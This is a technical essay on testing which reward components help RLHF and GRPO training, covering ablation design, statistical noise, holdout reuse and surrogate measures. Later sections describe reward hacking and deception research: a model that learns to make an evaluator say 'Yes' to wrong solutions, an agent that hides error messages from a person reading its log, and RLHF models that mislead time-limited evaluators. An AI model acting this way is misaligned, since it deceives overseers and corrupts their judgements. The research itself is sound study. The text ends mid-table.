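To measure a component's marginal effect, researchers have to train one policy with it and another without it. Some do this in steps, starting with one component and adding another each time they train a new policy from the same starting point. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, ran such a series with components simple enough to write as short formulas and scored the policies with a gold reward.

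### From length to a rule for closed questions

Kim and Seo wanted to find out what a learned reward model responds to, so they looked for a readable reward that would also raise the learned model's score when a policy maximized it. Their first reward was a length incentive:

LI = number of words / 100

In a preliminary study, a policy trained on length alone repeated itself. They therefore multiplied LI by a repetition penalty, the share of trigrams (runs of three words) that are distinct:

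RP = distinct trigrams / all trigrams

A text of n words has n − 2 trigrams, so LI · RP is almost exactly the number of distinct trigrams divided by 100. Repeating a paragraph does not increase this reward, but adding a new sentence does, even if it is off-topic. Kim and Seo found that the reward often encouraged irrelevant material. They then multiplied it by query relevance (QR), the similarity between question and response according to Contriever, a model built to match questions with documents.

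The last step used different rewards for open questions, which have many good answers (such as "How can I make a good first impression?"), and closed questions, which have only one (such as the number of films in a series). Open questions kept the reward LI · RP · QR. For closed questions, the reward became RP times the response's similarity to a reference answer, rescaled to the range of LI. GPT-4 sorted the questions, and Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100. On closed questions, this step removes the length incentive and query relevance as well as adding a component, and it uses reference answers, which the earlier rewards did not use.

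Kim and Seo trained policies with PPO for up to 5,000 steps on requests from the Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm datasets. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 805 AlpacaEval prompts with both the proxy reward and the gold reward, a 34-billion-parameter model called StarlingRM-34B. A proxy reward succeeded if the two scores rose together throughout training. The table gives their Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the gold reward always rises with the proxy and −1 if it always falls as the proxy rises.

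| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition penalty | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition penalty × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a separate rule for closed questions | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With length alone, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of training. Singhal and colleagues had reported in 2023 that length works well as a reward, but they trained for at most 400 steps. A team that stopped at 400 steps would have approved a component that later severely reduced the gold reward. The repetition penalty made the fall much smaller, and adding relevance prevented the drastic drop. Relevance by itself failed. The gold reward behaved much as it did with length alone, so the benefit of relevance depended on the components already present.

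A Spearman correlation measures how consistently the gold reward rises, so a reward that rises slowly but steadily scores 1, even if it ends below one that jumps early and then fluctuates. Each figure also comes from about ten checkpoints in a training run, and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.99 is less certain than it looks.

### Which additions helped depends on the measure

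Kim and Seo also tested the AlpacaFarm policies on other measures. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 judged the policy's answers better than those of an older OpenAI model. SuperNI tests whether the policy can still follow precise instructions, by measuring how much its answers to 119 unseen tasks overlap with reference answers. The last column is the accuracy of the reward itself on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), where guessing scores 50%.

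| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | SuperNI | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.2 | 34.9 | |
| Length | 24.1 | 7.4 | 52.2 |
| Length × repetition penalty | 41.6 | 13.1 | 51.2 |
| Length × repetition penalty × relevance | 41.5 | 22.6 | 45.4 |
| With a separate rule for closed questions | 37.2 | 34.9 | 59.5 |
| StarlingRM-34B, the gold reward | 44.0 | 17.3 | 85.1 |

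Each of the three additions raised the SuperNI score, and the rule for closed questions raised it most. The repetition penalty raised the win rate on AlpacaFarm by 17.5 points, relevance made no difference, and the rule for closed questions lowered it by 4.3 points. On Anthropic-HH, the same rule left the win rate almost unchanged (23.2 to 23.4) but cut the average answer from 305 tokens to 243. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so part of the drop on AlpacaFarm may reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones.

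On SuperNI, training on length reduced the score from 34.9 to 7.4, and the components added afterward only brought it back to where it started.

Training directly on the gold reward produced the best win rate but halved the SuperNI score, while training on Kim and Seo's complete reward preserved the ability that SuperNI measures. Even a perfect correlation with this gold reward would therefore not guarantee a policy that does well on a broader objective.

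As a control for the last step, they assigned the two question types at random. The SuperNI score was 28.4, compared with 22.6 without a separate rule and 34.9 with GPT-4's labels. About half the gain therefore came from using the second rule on some questions, regardless of which, and the other half from choosing the right ones. The random labels gave a win rate of 34.8, lower than both alternatives.

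Rewards that ranked responses more accurately on RewardBench did not always train better policies. Accuracy fell when the repetition penalty was added and again when relevance was added, mostly because accuracy on reasoning questions dropped from 57.7 to 54.4 and then to 42.0. Over the same two additions, the SuperNI score tripled, so screening components by ranking accuracy would have excluded both. The complete reward also ranked responses less accurately than UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model (70.6), yet on AlpacaFarm it trained a policy with a higher win rate (37.2 against 34.1) and a higher SuperNI score (34.9 against 28.8). On Anthropic-HH, UltraRM-13B's policy had the higher win rate.

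Multiplying the components worked better than adding them, with a win rate of 37.2 against 36.2 and a SuperNI score of 34.9 against 31.4. This may be because a sum can reward repetition. For example, a 300-word answer with no repeated trigrams has LI = 3 and RP = 1. Repeating the whole answer once raises LI to 6 and lowers RP to about 0.5, so the product stays at about 3 while the sum rises from 4 to about 6.5. In the experiment, the sum produced modestly longer and more repetitive answers.

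Kim and Seo acknowledge that one gold model may not represent the truth, that about 800 prompts are too few to cover all kinds of request, and that automatic judges have their own biases. They do not claim that the results extend to safety or reasoning. They also designed the features step by step to raise the gold reward, then used the same gold reward to evaluate the result. When they trained two stronger models on the complete reward for 10,000 steps, the gold reward still tended to rise with the proxy, but it levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger.

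### Advertising text and a live test

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar series of experiments from Baidu, a Chinese search company that uses a language model to write advertisements. Baidu's goal is conversion, meaning that a viewer clicks on the advertisement and then does what the advertiser wants, such as buying something. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on five configurations and compared them after 150 steps.

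| Reward | Structure | Conversion (%) | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.937 | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + predicted conversion | 0.834 | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.824 | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + semantic quality | 0.812 | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, some assigned to single tokens | 0.815 | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the conversion rate, but the advertisements became repetitive and less accurate, less relevant and less compliant with advertising rules. The diversity reward, which penalizes common phrases, and the semantic reward fixed these problems. Together they also removed 0.266 of the 0.322 percentage points that the conversion reward had added to the conversion rate.

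This may not have been a real loss, because the conversion figures appear to be predictions from the model that supplied the reward. The policy with the highest prediction may have found phrases that the model scores too highly, and the later components would then have removed a false gain. Alternatively, they may have removed phrases that do increase sales. Wang and colleagues describe the later policies as improving more slowly on conversion, so the gap at step 150 may reflect slower improvement as well as a lower maximum.

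The last row uses the same rewards as before. Wang and colleagues changed only how training assigns the penalties, so that those for overused phrases and banned words apply to the tokens responsible instead of the whole advertisement. The small gains in all four columns therefore come from the change in credit assignment, not from a new component.

A live test could have settled the question about conversion, but Wang and colleagues report one only for the final system. Its conversion rate was 9.19% higher, in relative terms, than that of an older production model. A version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned without any of these rewards had gained 5.25%. If both figures use the same baseline, the final system converted about 3.7% better than the fine-tuned model. In a blind comparison of 300 pairs, human annotators preferred the final system's text 49% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 9% of the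 time. These results support the final system as a whole, but they cannot show whether advertisements written without the diversity or semantic reward would have sold more.

### A penalty that repairs an earlier reward

A component can also look valuable because it undoes harm from another component. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, wanted a model to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-7B on solutions in which they had replaced the 80% most predictable steps with a marker for a skipped step. Then they trained it with GRPO on up to four rewards:

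- Two points for a correct answer.
- One point if markers made up at least 80% of the steps, or half a point for at least 50%.
- A one-point penalty for more than 100 markers.
- A one-point penalty for a response of more than 3,500 tokens.

The table shows accuracy and average length on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
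|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 298 | 88.2% | 3,704 |
| Fine-tuned, before reward training | 78.5% | 170 | 85.9% | 2,776 |
| Correctness and skipping | 75.9% | 557 | 51.0% | 4,083 |
| + penalty on the number of markers | 78.7% | 458 | 85.0% | 2,694 |
| + penalty on length | 79.2% | 168 | 85.0% | 2,439 |

With only the first two rewards, MATH-500 accuracy collapsed and responses became longer instead of shorter. Li and colleagues attribute this to policies that produce too many useless markers. If markers count as steps, a response with 40 written steps can reach the 80% threshold for the full skipping reward by adding 160 markers, without leaving anything out. Once more than 100 markers incur a penalty, a policy can earn the full reward without penalty only if it writes at most 25 steps.

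The penalty on markers raised MATH-500 accuracy by 34 points, the largest gain from any addition in these experiments, but it did so by correcting a problem that the skipping reward had caused. Li and colleagues did not report a run with the correctness reward alone, so it is unknown whether the other three components together improved on it. Compared with the fine-tuned model that reward training started from, the complete reward shortened MATH-500 responses by 12% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It hardly changed the length of GSM8K responses. Most of the reduction in response length relative to the original model came from fine-tuning.

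### Two components that work better together

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence, as in a medical diagnosis. They included a run with correctness as the only reward. The other rewards were evidence coverage, the share of observed details that the reasoning addresses, and directionality, which is highest when the reasoning moves from evidence to explanation. A judge model scored both of these process rewards.

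The table gives average accuracy on 11 tasks that Salimi and colleagues kept out of training.

| Components | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Correctness and coverage | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness and directionality | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| All three | 52.1 | 54.1 |

For Qwen3-4B, the process rewards added 0.4 and 0.3 points when used separately but 2.2 points together. For the DeepSeek model, they added 0.5 and 0.1 points separately and 3.5 together. These scores depend only on the final answers, not on the judge model's opinion of the reasoning. Scores for the reasoning are weaker evidence because, as Salimi and colleagues note, they rely on the same kind of judgement as the training rewards.

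The gain from each added component is too small to trust. Task scores move in steps of 0.25 or 0.4 points, which implies 400 or 250 questions per task. With that many questions, random variation in which ones were chosen is enough to give each average a standard error of about 0.8 points. The combined gain is more convincing, especially since the complete reward beat a reward for correctness alone on all 11 tasks with each of four models.

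It is less certain that the two process rewards complement each other. Salimi and colleagues weighted the components equally, at 1/2 each with two components and 1/3 each with three. Scaling all the weights down together usually has no effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. But process rewards made up half the total weight in the two-component runs and two thirds in the full run. The full run's larger gain might come from this greater weight on process rather than from combining two different process rewards. A run with correctness and coverage, with coverage at twice the weight of correctness, would test this.

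Many other experiments change only one weight at a time. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), which trains models to act in simulated environments, removes one reward term in each ablation run and keeps the other weights, the starting model and the training budget the same.

### Adding in order, removing one, or testing every subset

The four runs on Qwen3-4B show how much the design of an experiment affects a component's apparent value.

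| Measurement on Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Directionality |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when added to correctness alone | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Loss when removed from the complete reward | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Average of the two | 1.15 | 1.05 |

**Adding components in one order** shows how the reward developed and where a new fault appeared. The gains always add up to the total, here 2.2 points, but each component's share depends on the order, as with the length bonus in the four-response example. Adding coverage first credits it with 0.4 points and directionality with 1.8, while adding it second credits them with 1.9 and 0.3.

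Removing one component from the complete reward shows whether that component is still needed. The losses from removing each component separately need not add up to the components' combined contribution. In this case they total 3.7 points, more than the 2.2 that both components contributed, because each removal also loses the benefit of having the two together. In *SurgQ-VLM* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about surgical videos, removing any single component lowered the score by about 1.9 points, although the components' weights ranged from 0.05 to 1. Equal losses like these don't show how much each component contributed. The components may only work as a set, or the run with the complete reward may have scored well by chance.

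Removal can also make useful components look worthless. Suppose two relevance checks are near copies, and either one raises the true objective by five points. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so a team might wrongly conclude that it can drop both. *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (2025) concludes that all five of its components matter because removing any one lowered performance. But the two most important alone scored 80.7 on the larger model, compared with 81.4 for all five. The removal runs alone would not show how little the other three add as a group.

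Adding a component and removing it sometimes give similar estimates of its effect. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), a paper on training robots, found that adding a component for generating rewards to a simpler reward raised the success rate by 3.3 points, and that removing it from the complete system lowered the rate by 2.7 points.

**Testing every subset** answers both questions and also reveals interactions. With n components, it takes 2ⁿ configurations, including the one with none of them, while adding in one order or removing one at a time takes n + 1. For five components, that is 32 configurations against 6, or 96 training runs against 18 if each configuration gets three. Researchers can then summarize a component's contribution by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average, over all possible orders of adding the components, of the gain when component i arrives:

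φᵢ = average over orders of [v(earlier components and i) − v(earlier components)]

where v is the score of a policy trained on the given components. The last row of the table above is the Shapley value of each process reward, and the two values add up to 2.2. *ReShap* (2026) uses this formula to explain which features of a situation influence a policy's decision, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to divide credit among cooperating AI agents. When there are too many subsets, the latter averages over a random sample of orders, which gives an unbiased estimate. Applying this to reward components is more expensive, since every new value of v requires a training run.

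Averaging a component's effect over the orders in which components are added can hide that it helps in some sets and harms in others. *GeometryZero* (2025) tested five of the eight subsets of three additions to GRPO for geometry problems: an auxiliary reward, a mask that controls when this reward applies, and a length reward.

| Additions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.63 |
| Length reward | 56.50 |
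| Auxiliary reward | 54.72 |
| Auxiliary reward and mask | 55.88 |
| Auxiliary reward, mask and length reward | 57.47 |

The auxiliary reward lowered accuracy by 0.91 points on its own, so a team adding one component at a time might have abandoned it after the first run. With its mask, it raised accuracy by 0.25 points over plain GRPO, and by 0.97 points when the length reward was already present. The table has no run that combines the auxiliary and length rewards without the mask, so readers cannot tell from it how much the mask contributes to the complete design.

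Testing the form of a component can matter as much as testing whether to include it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts its scores for reasoning steps according to whether the final answer is right, so that fluent but wrong solutions don't gain from them. Keeping the step scores but removing this adjustment lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 74.9% to 67.8%. Researchers who tested only the unadjusted scores would have learned little about the component they eventually used.

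### How chance and training length affect the verdict

Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the sampling of responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with three seeds on each of three rewards: exact matches only, partial credit for overlapping words, and partial credit plus a format reward. Adding the format reward gave the best result with two seeds, but partial credit alone was better with the third. A team using only one seed could therefore have concluded either that the format reward helped or that it hurt.

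Of the three rewards, the one for exact matches came last with all three seeds when training lengths were equal, but with only two seeds when each was trained to its full length. If the rewards made no difference, the chance that one of them would come last with all three seeds is 11%. For a reward named in advance, the chance would be (1/3)³, or about 4%, but the researchers had not named one.

The same reasoning applies to removal experiments, which usually compare every reduced reward with the same complete one. Suppose that none of five components has any effect and each configuration is run once. The complete reward then has a 1/6 chance of scoring highest, which would make all five removals appear harmful. *Scene-Designer* (2026), which presents a system for designing three-dimensional rooms, reports that removing any of its three rewards lowers performance. With three components that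 have no effect, the probability of this result is 1/4, so the finding needs support from the size of the losses or from repeated runs.

*Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) added rewards one after another with four starting models, and every addition improved performance on all four. Such consistency is harder to explain by chance than a gain on one model. Individual figures can still mislead, as one of the largest reported gains, 6.7 points on the 2025 AIME, amounts to two of the 30 problems.

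The result can also depend on training length, as it did with Kim and Seo's length reward. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, a policy trained without any auxiliary rewards collapsed into excessive tool use, and the run ended at about step 600. Another run removed only the cost component but paused at about step 250, too early to rule out a similar collapse, so the guide rates that evidence as weak.

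### Why published results favour added components

Researchers usually publish ablations to justify a design they have already chosen. They drop components that fail early on and rarely publish those runs. They also tend to tune the weights for the complete reward, so the ablation compares a tuned reward with an untuned one. If the weights were retuned after removing a component, performance might drop less, or not at all.

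The published conclusions fit this pattern. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to ask clarifying questions about images, calls its rewards "jointly necessary" because removing any of them hurt performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that two rewards together beat either one alone. Even the failures described above mostly come from papers in which a later component fixes the problem. These papers present a reward for length or for skipping steps as a stage toward a working design, and a component that never worked would not naturally fit in them.

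The choice of outcome can also make a component look effective, since most components improve whatever they measure. *DHRCL* (2026) trains models to write code and adds a reward for matching the structure of a reference program. This clearly increased structural similarity but raised the share of programs that passed their tests by only 0.6 points. *DHRCL* presents better structure as the main effect and the gain in passing programs as a possible secondary one.

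## Deciding whether to keep a component

A team choosing whether to keep a component in its own reward model has no published design to defend. Before testing the component, it can decide which outcome matters and how large a gain would justify keeping it. It can then run an experiment that could show the component is useless.

### An acceptance test

The test mainly compares training with the component to training without it, using the same starting model, prompts, algorithm, β and number of steps, so that extra training or a better start can't explain any gain. This requires at least one more training run. Checking the ranking accuracy of the two rewards takes far less compute and can eliminate hopeless candidates, but it can't replace the training runs. Shang and colleagues devised versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much harm each error does, and concluded that even these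 capture only part of what makes a reward model effective.

Training with several seeds, both with and without the component, shows how much of the difference in scores could be chance. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s = 1, three seeds per side give a standard error of 0.8 points, and reducing it to 0.5 requires eight per side, or 16 runs in total. The choice of test prompts adds noise that extra seeds don't reduce, but scoring both policies on the same prompts helps. If the policies get different yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of prompts, the standard error from prompt choice is about one point with 2,000 shared prompts. With separate prompts for each policy and success rates near 50%, the same precision requires 5,000 prompts per policy.

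A new component can also change how strongly the reward affects the policy, as adding a copy of an existing reward model does. On the earlier best-of-n curve, the true value is d − 0.2d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it peaks at d = 2.5. A component that only magnifies the existing reward might move the policy from d = 1.5 to the peak, raising the true value from 1.05 to 1.25. If the policy was already at the peak, the same component might move it to d = 3.5, and the true value would fall back to 1.05. The component adds no information in either case, and a comparison at equal d shows no difference. Measuring the divergence is easy because it needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled responses. Comparing at equal d is an imperfect control when response lengths differ, since longer responses accumulate divergence over more tokens. A team should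 still check the marginal effect, which is the result at equal β, but it mixes the component's information with its strength.

Comparing the policies along the whole training curve rules out components that help only at first, as Kim and Seo's length reward did. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model rewarded according to an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution. When training continued far past the point where accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Early stopping could avoid the collapse but did not remove the weakness. This comparison requires longer runs and an evaluation at every checkpoint.

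The scores should come from judgements that the team has used neither to build the reward nor to tune its weights. Otherwise, a component may score well because it shares the judge's errors. Switching to a judge model from another company is not always enough, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that errors can transfer across judges from different model families. Human judgements or factual checks cost more. A team that saves money by sending people only the responses on which its judge models disagree would miss the errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement improved a reward model no more than choosing them at random. In a test, choosing responses at random also gives an unbiased average.

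The team should also measure attributes the component does not cover. This can reveal displacement, as when the chatbot rewarded for anecdotes stopped explaining things. People who compare the two policies' responses without seeing the rubric may notice a loss that nobody thought to list. These checks require more judging and produce more false alarms. If the team tests 20 unaffected attributes at a 5% significance level, on average one will appear to have changed.

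An addition can make an older component redundant or harmful, so the team needs to remove each older component in turn and retrain. With three seeds per configuration, testing a fifth component takes six runs, and retesting the other four takes another 12. If that is too many runs, the team can sample responses from the new policy, collect fresh judgements and compute each older component's covariance with those judgements. A negative covariance suggests that a slightly smaller weight would help, though it doesn't show what full removal would do.

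### Picking the best of many candidates

Even a careful test becomes unreliable when a team uses it to choose among many candidates. Suppose a team tries 20 components that have no effect and measures each gain with an independent standard error of one point. The largest measured gain will still be about 1.9 points on average. If the test wrongly passes 5% of useless components, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%. A team that picked the best of 20 such components in each of five rounds, with new baseline runs each time, would report gains totalling about nine points without improving anything.

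Sharing one set of baseline runs among all the candidates doesn't solve the problem. If half the variance in each measured gain comes from the baseline, the top candidate's apparent gain falls to about 1.3 points on average, but a shared baseline that scores low by chance makes every candidate look good.

The simplest remedy is to retest the winner with new seeds and prompts. A useless component's measured gain in the retest is zero on average, however well it did in the first round. Requiring a larger gain in the first round also works, but it rejects more good components. A threshold of three standard errors keeps the chance of any false pass among the 20 below 3%, but a component with a real gain of two points would pass only 16% of the time. If that component reached a retest at the 5% significance level, with the same standard error, it would pass 64% of the time.

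Once the results on a set of prompts influence the next design, those prompts are no longer a fresh test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how misleading a reused holdout set can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled them at random, and split them into a training half and a holdout half. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both halves, but because the labels were random, no classifier could beat 50% on new data. A team makes the same mistake if it uses a holdout set to choose which reward components to keep, then measures the accuracy of the combined reward on that same set.

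### Ways to reuse a holdout set

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout set. The analyst submits a rule that gives each example a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a candidate reward ranks a pair correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm compares the rule's average scores on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a slightly random threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is used up, it returns no more results. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

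The guarantee assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from the population of interest, that scores have a fixed range, and that the analyst sees the holdout set only through the algorithm. The number of questions the analyst can ask then grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticizes this limit and proposes an alternative that can test a wider class of hypotheses.

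Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address a narrower problem that is closer to building a reward step by step. In a machine learning competition, participants submit models one after another and see each one's score on hidden data. The Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants can't exploit small chance differences. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many models someone submits.

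Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays close to the truth, with an error that grows very slowly as submissions increase. They assume independent examples and scores with a fixed range, but place no limit on the number of submissions or how participants choose them. The guarantee covers only the best model so far, which is enough for a team that wants to know whether rₖ beats rₖ₋₁. It also assumes a single sequence of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The same would apply to colleagues who each keep their own running best and share what they learn.

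In practice, Blum and Hardt set the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two models on the same examples. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a real competition, and it produced almost the same ranking as the organizer's own system, which had overfitted little. They suggest that overfitting is often mild because people check only whether their latest model clearly beats the last one, and so follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it. The rule protects the accuracy of the published score, but it is too lenient for deciding which components to keep. If 20 useless components each have to beat the old model by one standard error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 97%.

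Fresh data is usually the better choice when candidates are few. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that its estimates of ranking accuracy for 20 candidate rewards are all within five points. A standard bound requires about 1,340 labelled comparisons per candidate, or 27,000 in total if each gets its own set. The theorem for Thresholdout, with a budget of five failures, would require about 23 million. The Ladder's theorem would require several hundred thousand to track the best candidate that closely, and would require fewer than fresh sets only after a few hundred candidates. These are worst-case figures. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their Thresholdout proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 holdout examples.

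Reusing a holdout set saves even less when people judge the trained policies. The same labelled comparisons can test many reward models, but each new policy produces new responses that people have to judge anyway, so changing the prompts as well adds little to the cost. Reuse is more attractive for mathematics problems, where a program can check any answer.

### One training run, several verdicts

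Fresh data and restricted access protect against chance results, but they don't help if the measure is wrong. Seemingly minor choices about measurement can reverse the decision about whether to keep a component. In a small 2026 experiment, one researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with three versions of an accuracy reward. One gave credit if the correct number appeared anywhere in the response, another if it was the last number, and the third if it was inside the answer tags that the prompt asked for.

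The table shows two measurements of each trained model. In the middle column, the model always chose its most probable next token, and a separate judge model read its final answer. In the last column, the model sampled its tokens at random, and a program took the last number as the answer.

| Reward used in training | Most probable tokens, judge model | Random sampling, last number |
|---|---|---|
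| None (starting model) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Correct number anywhere | 46% | 34.3% |
| Correct last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Correct number in tags | 48% | 28.2% |

The last-number reward lowered accuracy by 14 points on one measure and raised it by 6 on the other. Of the trained models, the one rewarded for a number in tags scored best in the middle column and worst in the last. It improved more on the measure its own reward uses, accuracy inside the tags, which rose from 10% to 27%. Most of that gain probably came from formatting, as the share of responses with the required tags rose from 42% to 89%.

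The experiment is too small to rank the three rewards. It used one seed per reward, a model with half a billion parameters, 100 training problems and 50 test problems. On 50 problems, a drop of 14 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The two measurements also differ in how answers were scored and how the model chose its tokens. The untrained model scored about 44% when a program took the last number from its most probable response, so the choice of tokens seems to explain most of the gap between the columns for the untrained model. A team can avoid this ambiguity by testing its policy with the sampling settings users will get, and by having someone read a sample of the answers that the program marks wrong.

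### Short-term measures of a late outcome

A team can't wait a year to learn whether people can still maintain programs written by a coding assistant. For such outcomes, it must rely on surrogates, which are early measures that stand in for the late outcome. A change can improve a surrogate that normally predicts good outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which is called the surrogate paradox.

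Suppose half of a chatbot's users are keen. They use it for 40 minutes a week, and 90% renew their subscriptions. The other half use it for 20 minutes, and 50% renew. Each extra minute therefore goes with two more percentage points of renewals. A new component then makes the chatbot long-winded, which adds five minutes to everyone's weekly use. Based on this pattern, we would expect renewals to rise by ten points, but users find the extra minutes annoying, and renewals fall by five points. Keenness had caused both the longer use and the renewals, and the component made nobody keener. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such errors can occur even when a change affects the later outcome only through the early measures, as it does here.

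In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early measures into one prediction, called a surrogate index. The method starts with older data that contain both the early measures S and the late outcome Y, along with background facts X, such as the type of user. From these it estimates

μ(S, X) = average of Y, given S and X

In the new experiment, where only S and X are available so far, a component's estimated effect is the average μ for users of the policy trained with it minus the average μ for users of the policy trained without it.

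*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. Unconfoundedness means that nothing hidden influences both which policy a user gets and the user's outcome. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy means that once we know S and X, knowing the user's policy does not help predict Y any further. It fails if the component changes something that none of the early measures record, such as the readability of code, or if a hidden trait like keenness affects both S and Y. Comparability means that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

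Adding more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, as *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) notes, because together they can capture more of the ways a component affects the outcome. But more measures alone don't remove a hidden common cause of the measures and the outcome. Reward training also threatens comparability through Goodhart's law. For example, user ratings may stop predicting later satisfaction once a policy has been trained to raise them. An acceptance test should therefore use early measures that aren't part of the reward.

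The evidence that surrogates work comes mostly from business, where companies can eventually check the late outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used data from 1,098 test arms at Netflix to predict effects on day 63 from the first 14 days of data on the same measure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". The statistical conclusions matched those from day 63 about 95% of the time. However, recall for changes that merited a launch based on the day-63 results was 79% and 65%, so the predictions missed at least a fifth of those changes.

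*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from a surrogate index, which combines early measures to predict a late outcome, could not be distinguished from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Both studies support using early measures to predict the late outcome, but the business changes they tested had not been optimized against that prediction thousands of times, as a language model is against its reward.

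### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

A human judgement is also a surrogate if the evaluator sees only part of what the system did. Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, and an empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt.

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 2, not attempting is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because nobody knows that it needs fixing. Honest attempts are then worth 0.5 on average, and attempts that hide errors are worth 0. If an evaluator sees an empty log and thinks the probability of a hidden failure is p, they value that log at −2p. Attempts that hide errors therefore appear to be worth 1 − p on average, or 0.8 when p = 0.2. At that p, a component that led the agent to hide errors would seem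 to add 0.3 while lowering the true value by 0.5. The evaluator would prefer such a component whenever p was below 0.5.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their theorem also covers a second fault, overjustification, where a policy gives up true value so that evaluators will underrate it less, for instance by filling the log with details nobody wants. The theorem applies when no policy both looks best to evaluators and is truly best. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, that the evaluator tends to choose whatever seems better on average, and that training has unlimited comparisons.

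Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that is given what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best action, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback still left the reward ambiguous. In the fourth setting, the agent still hid errors.

Experiments with people show a similar effect when evaluators lack time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program. The evaluators did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF. For the questions, the study used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs,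 it rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Evaluators' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
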